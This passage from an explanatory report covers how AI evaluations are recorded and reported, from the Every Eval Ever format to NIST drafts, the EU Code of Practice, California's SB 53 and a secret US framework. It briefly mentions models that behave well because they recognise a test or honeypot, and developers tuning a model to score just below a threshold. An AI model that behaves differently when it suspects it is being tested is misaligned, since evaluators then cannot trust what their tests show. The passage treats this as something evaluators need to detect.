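Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that translate the logs of HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect into the records, so evaluators don't have to fill them in by hand. The Inspect converter, for example, takes the model, dataset, prompt template, tools and limits from the log, along with the name and instructions of any model judge if the log has them. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

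A validator checks that each record has the required fields. Most fields are optional, and an unknown setting stays blank instead of taking a default value. Accepted records are permanent, and contributors visibly correct or retract errors. When two sources report different results, as they did for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, the database keeps both, along with the information that explains the difference.

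Item-level files can also show why a rerun gives a different score, which an average score alone cannot. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with the official one. On a reasoning test, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced text. On a product-matching test, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows.

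A format like this may spread more easily than a form. Developers often write model reports in a hurry, and every extra question on a form takes staff time. A converter reuses what the harness has already recorded, so each additional result takes almost no extra work. Outsiders can also convert published results without waiting for the developer.

Sharing evaluation results benefits both contributors and users. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on a model's page, with a link to the full record. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the collected results at up to $370,000, so researchers have good reason to reuse them.

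### A bare score, field by field

Suppose a developer announces that Model A scores 82% on benchmark B, and that qualified tax advisers average 79%. In this invented example, the full report contains the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Model A's developer, on November 3, 2026 |
| Model | Version of October 14, through the developer's public interface |
| Ability tested | Applying tax rules to a household's circumstances |
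| Items | All 500 in version 1.2 of benchmark B, public since March 2025 |
| Prompt | No solved examples; the best of six prompts tried on 100 other questions |
| Settings | Temperature 1, up to 32,000 tokens, no tools |
| Trials | One per item, on one model variant chosen before the test |
| Result | 410 correct, standard error 1.7 points |
| Scoring | Model judge; two tax lawyers also graded a random 200 responses, and the judge had wrongly passed 10 and wrongly failed 2 |
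| Human baseline | 12 advisers, all 500 items, graded by the same lawyers |
| Files | Harness version, prompts, judge's version and instructions, all responses and marks |

The test doesn't show whether Model A or the advisers are better, although the announcement puts Model A 3 points ahead. According to the scoring entry, the judge's pass rate was 4 points too high on the 200 responses that the lawyers graded. Correcting for this lowers Model A's score to about 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 83%, which includes the advisers' 79%.

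Other entries limit the conclusions a reader can draw from the score. The questions had been public for 19 months when this version of the model came out, so the model may have been trained on them, and the report doesn't include a check for that. The model also had no tools during the test, but staff at a tax firm would probably let it look up current rules.

Rerunning a test requires the model version, items, prompt, settings, harness and judge. If all of these are the same and the rerun gives a different score, the likely explanations are chance or a hidden change to the model. If the original report left out the prompt and the length limit, a difference in either could just as easily be the cause.

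A person still has to write the entries on the ability tested, the choice of prompt, the lawyers' grading and the advisers. These entries change the interpretation most, so a data format can't entirely replace a written report.

### Overlap, burden and empty compliance

Critics can fairly complain that there are too many templates, two of them with nearly the same name. The formats overlap less than their names suggest, because each describes something different:

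| Format | What one completed form or record describes | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report | Safety reviewers |
| Audit Card | An audit and the people who ran it | Officials relying on the audit |
| EvalCard | One model's scores on many benchmarks | People choosing a model |
| Eval Factsheet | One benchmark, without any model's score | People choosing a benchmark |
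| Every Eval Ever | One run of one model | Researchers comparing results |

Several templates collect the same facts, such as the metric and the prompt. A developer could store those facts once and use that data to fill in each template, as Evaluation Cards already does when it builds its pages from Every Eval Ever. But the number of data formats is growing too. OpenEval, for example, offers another shared structure for item-level results. Batzner and colleagues say they are working with similar projects to combine the results.

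The burden on small teams depends mostly on whether a template requires new research or only a description of work already done. STREAM's sample text describes a human baseline from 15 experts with doctorates, who had up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. A small developer can't afford that for every test, but STREAM lets developers leave out a human baseline if they explain why. A developer whose model is well behind the leading models can compare it with a stronger model instead.

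Reports that are complete but uninformative are harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations are badly flawed. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, an audit that nobody reviewed can get full marks for review if the report discloses that there was no review and explains why. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer meets a disclosure rule with weak or selective information.

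STREAM uses specific questions, such as whether anyone checked the answer key, instead of vague prompts such as how the developer made the test. This makes empty answers easier to spot, but a correct answer can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI correctly stated the virology test's answer format, but it took someone who knew the test to see what that meant for the result.

Leading developers have shown little sign so far of adopting the newer forms. None appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed even before their own work could have had an effect. Independent evaluators may have more reason to adopt a standard, since their work depends on being trusted. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, says it follows practices based on the AEF-1 standard in every model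 assessment.

Every Eval Ever has grown much faster, to about 230,000 results. In its May 2026 count, 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so most of the growth comes from collecting published results rather than from evaluators submitting their own. The count of 22,235 models is too high because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries.

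Use of the format by other projects is better evidence of adoption. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* shows that the developers of this free program for building websites have chosen the format for their own AI test results.

Many of the records are still sparse. The Evaluation Cards audit found missing settings, and the company or software that ran the model is also missing or unknown for 98% of the results. A converter can't recover a setting that the original evaluator never published, so better records depend on evaluators exporting their logs when they run the test.

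## Official guidance and legal duties to report evaluations

Several governments have set out which records evaluators should keep and what they should publish. Most of this guidance is voluntary, but laws in the European Union and California require the largest developers to report some of their tests. The US government also reviews frontier models before release, under a framework it has declined to publish.

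### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

Much of the official advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it as a draft on January 30, 2026. It is voluntary, and its main readers are technical staff who evaluate AI systems for developers, customers or third parties. It has three stages:

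1. The evaluator defines what to measure and what the results are for, then selects benchmarks and records what each one actually measures.
2. The evaluator designs the protocol, runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs.
3. The evaluator analyses the results and reports them.

According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important in the second stage, because a model may find the answers online. CAISI also thinks automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and are less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

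In the third stage, the evaluator should give a standard error or confidence interval and share the details of the test. NIST suggests considering results for each item as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Claims should go no further than the test supports. In the invented tax example, for instance, the developer couldn't say that Model A beats qualified advisers.

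No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Comments closed on March 31, and the International Network was still citing the January draft in July. NIST has since issued other drafts, including Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026) in July. In November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22. SI apparently stands for superintelligence, and uplift is the improvement in people's performance when an AI helps them.

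### What commenters wanted changed

Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to ask agents how confident they are, which the draft doesn't mention, and to report the worst failures as well as the average.

Benchmark errors especially distort measures of confidence. If an agent is confident in a correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the evaluator will conclude that the agent is overconfident. Removing τ-bench tasks with known grading errors improved predictability scores for almost every agent.

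They also want reports to distinguish between AI systems that assist a person and those that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but not for the second. They think transcripts are necessary for testing an agent's safety. In τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, a pattern that can't be seen from a pass rate.

The main difficulty with repeated runs is their cost. The researchers run each task five times, which for the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard would have cost about $200,000 instead of $40,000 at the prices Kapoor and colleagues paid. NIST could limit the expense by asking for repeated runs only when a report makes claims about dependability.

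Civil rights groups concentrated on the first stage. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied the draft to language models that recommend houses, looking for racial bias and steering (guiding buyers towards different neighbourhoods because of their race). NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, concludes that the most important decisions are about what to measure, because even a well-run evaluation can miss the worst harms if nobody chose to look for them.

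Suppose a benchmark marks a home recommendation as correct when the home fits the buyer's budget and has enough bedrooms. A model could score 100% while recommending different parts of town to Black and white buyers with identical requests. To detect this, an evaluator has to send the same request twice, changing only the buyer's race, and compare the recommendations.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) wants tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in housing, lending, employment and other high-stakes fields, with results for each protected group. Its letter asks NIST to "require" several of these steps, which voluntary guidance can't do. Results for each group are less precise than the overall result because they rest on fewer items. At 80% accuracy, a 500-item test has a standard error of 1.8 points, but splitting it into five groups of 100 items raises the standard error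 to 4 points for each group, so the evaluator needs more items.

In NFHA's trial, people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also asks for contingency plans in case a provider withdraws the model used as a judge.

### The International Network's guide

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide to automated evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. The guide builds on the NIST draft but is for third-party evaluators running tests that someone else designed.

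The guide doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies and the new field of open-world evaluations. Agent tests are outside its scope too, although many of its practices apply to them. An evaluator can follow the guide from start to finish to run GPQA Diamond, but it is much less useful for testing whether an agent will break rules.

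The Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, how it interacted with its environment, and how any model judge graded it. They should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. They should label each log as a debugging run, a tuning run or the final test, so that no one later mistakes a lucky tuning run for the result.

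The Network asks evaluators to report the purpose of the test, the uncertainty in the results and the reasoning effort used. They should also report any output that suggests the model had detected that it was being tested, and whether its safeguards were on.

The guide covers keeping records much more thoroughly than publishing them. Its practical chapters correspond to the first two stages of the NIST draft, and it has no separate chapter on analysis and reporting. An evaluator could therefore follow most of the guide, keep excellent logs and publish little more than a score with a margin of error. The logs would still be useful if a regulator or client later asked to see them.

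The glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes evaluators drafting their reports before they start work on the model, but the guide's steps call only for specifying the evaluation's purpose in advance. The Network also doesn't say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

### Canada's principles on what to share

In Canada's contribution to the Network's best-practice series, ISED proposes that every evaluator disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes that evaluators share as much as possible by default, but withhold dangerous material, attack methods, and test items that could leak into training data.

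How much to share depends on the audience. For a test of attacks on a model's safeguards, ISED would give the public a general description that doesn't help anyone repeat the attacks. Trusted bodies, such as a government institute, could see the methods under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details to fix the weaknesses.

ISED also suggests publishing part of a benchmark and keeping the rest hidden as a control. If a model scores 90% on 200 public items and 75% on 200 similar hidden ones, the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and contamination is a likely explanation. A small gap doesn't rule out contamination, which can raise both scores. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

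These principles let the evaluator decide what is too dangerous to publish. An evaluator could hide a weak method by calling it sensitive, and the public could not tell unless a trusted body had seen the original and was free to comment.

### TEVV-Athlon: assessments built by the user

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the finished assessment, "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

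A hospital might want to know whether a note-taking assistant saves doctors time without adding errors. The blocks of its evaluation could cover accuracy and time saved. The events could be a benchmark of recorded consultations and a month's trial on one ward, so the benchmark would be only part of the evidence.

A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes the draft's decision to start from objectives, because organisations can become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. However, this flexibility makes results harder to compare, so two hospitals that design their own assessments may learn a lot about their own systems but be unable to tell which is better. The comment period for the draft ended on October 6.

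### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess *systemic risks*, such as help with chemical weapons or a loss of human control. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

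The Network's guide points out that the Code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

| Requirement | Meaning | A failure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is sound for the setting tested | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | A model behaves well because it recognises a honeypot |
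| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same model, data, code and conditions | The report leaves out the prompt |

The company sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model, including the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. Five samples give the office a good idea of what a test looks like but are a weak check on the marking. If 10% of the marks were wrong, all five samples would still be marked correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

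The Code also requires independent external evaluations, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. The public gets much less information than the AI Office, because companies publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore be able to reproduce an evaluation that nobody else has enough information to repeat.

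### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages these risks. For models used inside the company, the developer must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them.

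A developer may redact trade secrets and details that could harm security. But it must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. METR had to negotiate a similar right to disclose redactions in its assessment of Anthropic. In California, a court can order a developer to pay up to $1 million for a violation if the attorney general sues.

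SB 53 is vague about the tests themselves. It doesn't prescribe confidence intervals, numbers of trials, prompts or checks on a model judge, so a summary could comply with the law and still fail most of STREAM's criteria. The state also doesn't routinely rerun the tests or inspect the logs.

The EU's and California's reporting duties concern severe risks, so they do not apply to a mathematics or coding score in a product announcement unless the developer also uses it to assess such a risk. Voluntary guidance therefore largely covers the scores that buyers see most often.

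### The unpublished US framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

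The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. TNW reports that a mandatory 90-day review had shrunk to this voluntary window.

The White House said it had finished the framework by August 1 but declined to release it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would see the details, according to the AI Now Institute. On August 7, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the full text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).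 It sued four government bodies on September 1.

The government soon released 132 pages but redacted almost everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked the White House to publish the framework.

Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether national security was the reason for the secrecy. There is a reasonable security case for hiding the tests. They could contain working methods for breaking into computers. Publishing a threshold might show foreign governments which abilities worry US agencies most, and could let a developer tune a model to score just below it. ISED's principles would also keep much of this material from the public.

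The argument for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the framework. The executive order describes the benchmarking process as classified but doesn't say the same of the voluntary framework. The government could publish who takes part, what access they give, who makes each decision and how a developer can dispute one, without revealing any test items. In their letter, the organisations ask for the "parameters of the process", a much smaller request than asking for the tests themselves. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, argues that sharing the terms and criteria with only a few powerful people invites corruption, as well as mistakes that greater openness could prevent.

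Secret criteria also make it harder to check the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. If the threshold moved after a test, the public would not know. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

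An assessor with clearance could confirm that the threshold was fixed before the test without revealing what it was. But the proposed centers work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose decisions they would be checking, than of the developers.

### Who reports, to whom, and who checks

| Document | Who reports | To whom | Detail | Who checks |
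|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Any evaluator, voluntarily | Readers of the results | Methods, uncertainty, possibly item results and transcripts | No official body |
| International Network's guide | Third-party evaluators, voluntarily | Mostly left open | Full logs to keep; less to publish | No official body |
| Canadian principles | Any evaluator, voluntarily | The public, trusted bodies and developers | Varies with the audience | No official body |
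| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Organisations assessing AI systems, voluntarily | Mainly the organisation itself | Depends on its goals | The organisation |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Results and sample responses | AI Office and outside evaluators |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers, by law | The public; the state for internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Attorney general, who can sue |
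| US framework | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | Unpublished | NSA, with no outside validation |

The most detailed guidance on reporting evaluations is voluntary, while the law only requires developers to publish summaries. Lawmakers could narrow this gap without exposing dangerous material by requiring every published summary to state the model version, the number of items and trials, the margin of error, and how often a model judge agreed with people. A developer that had followed the NIST draft and the Network's guide would already have this information.
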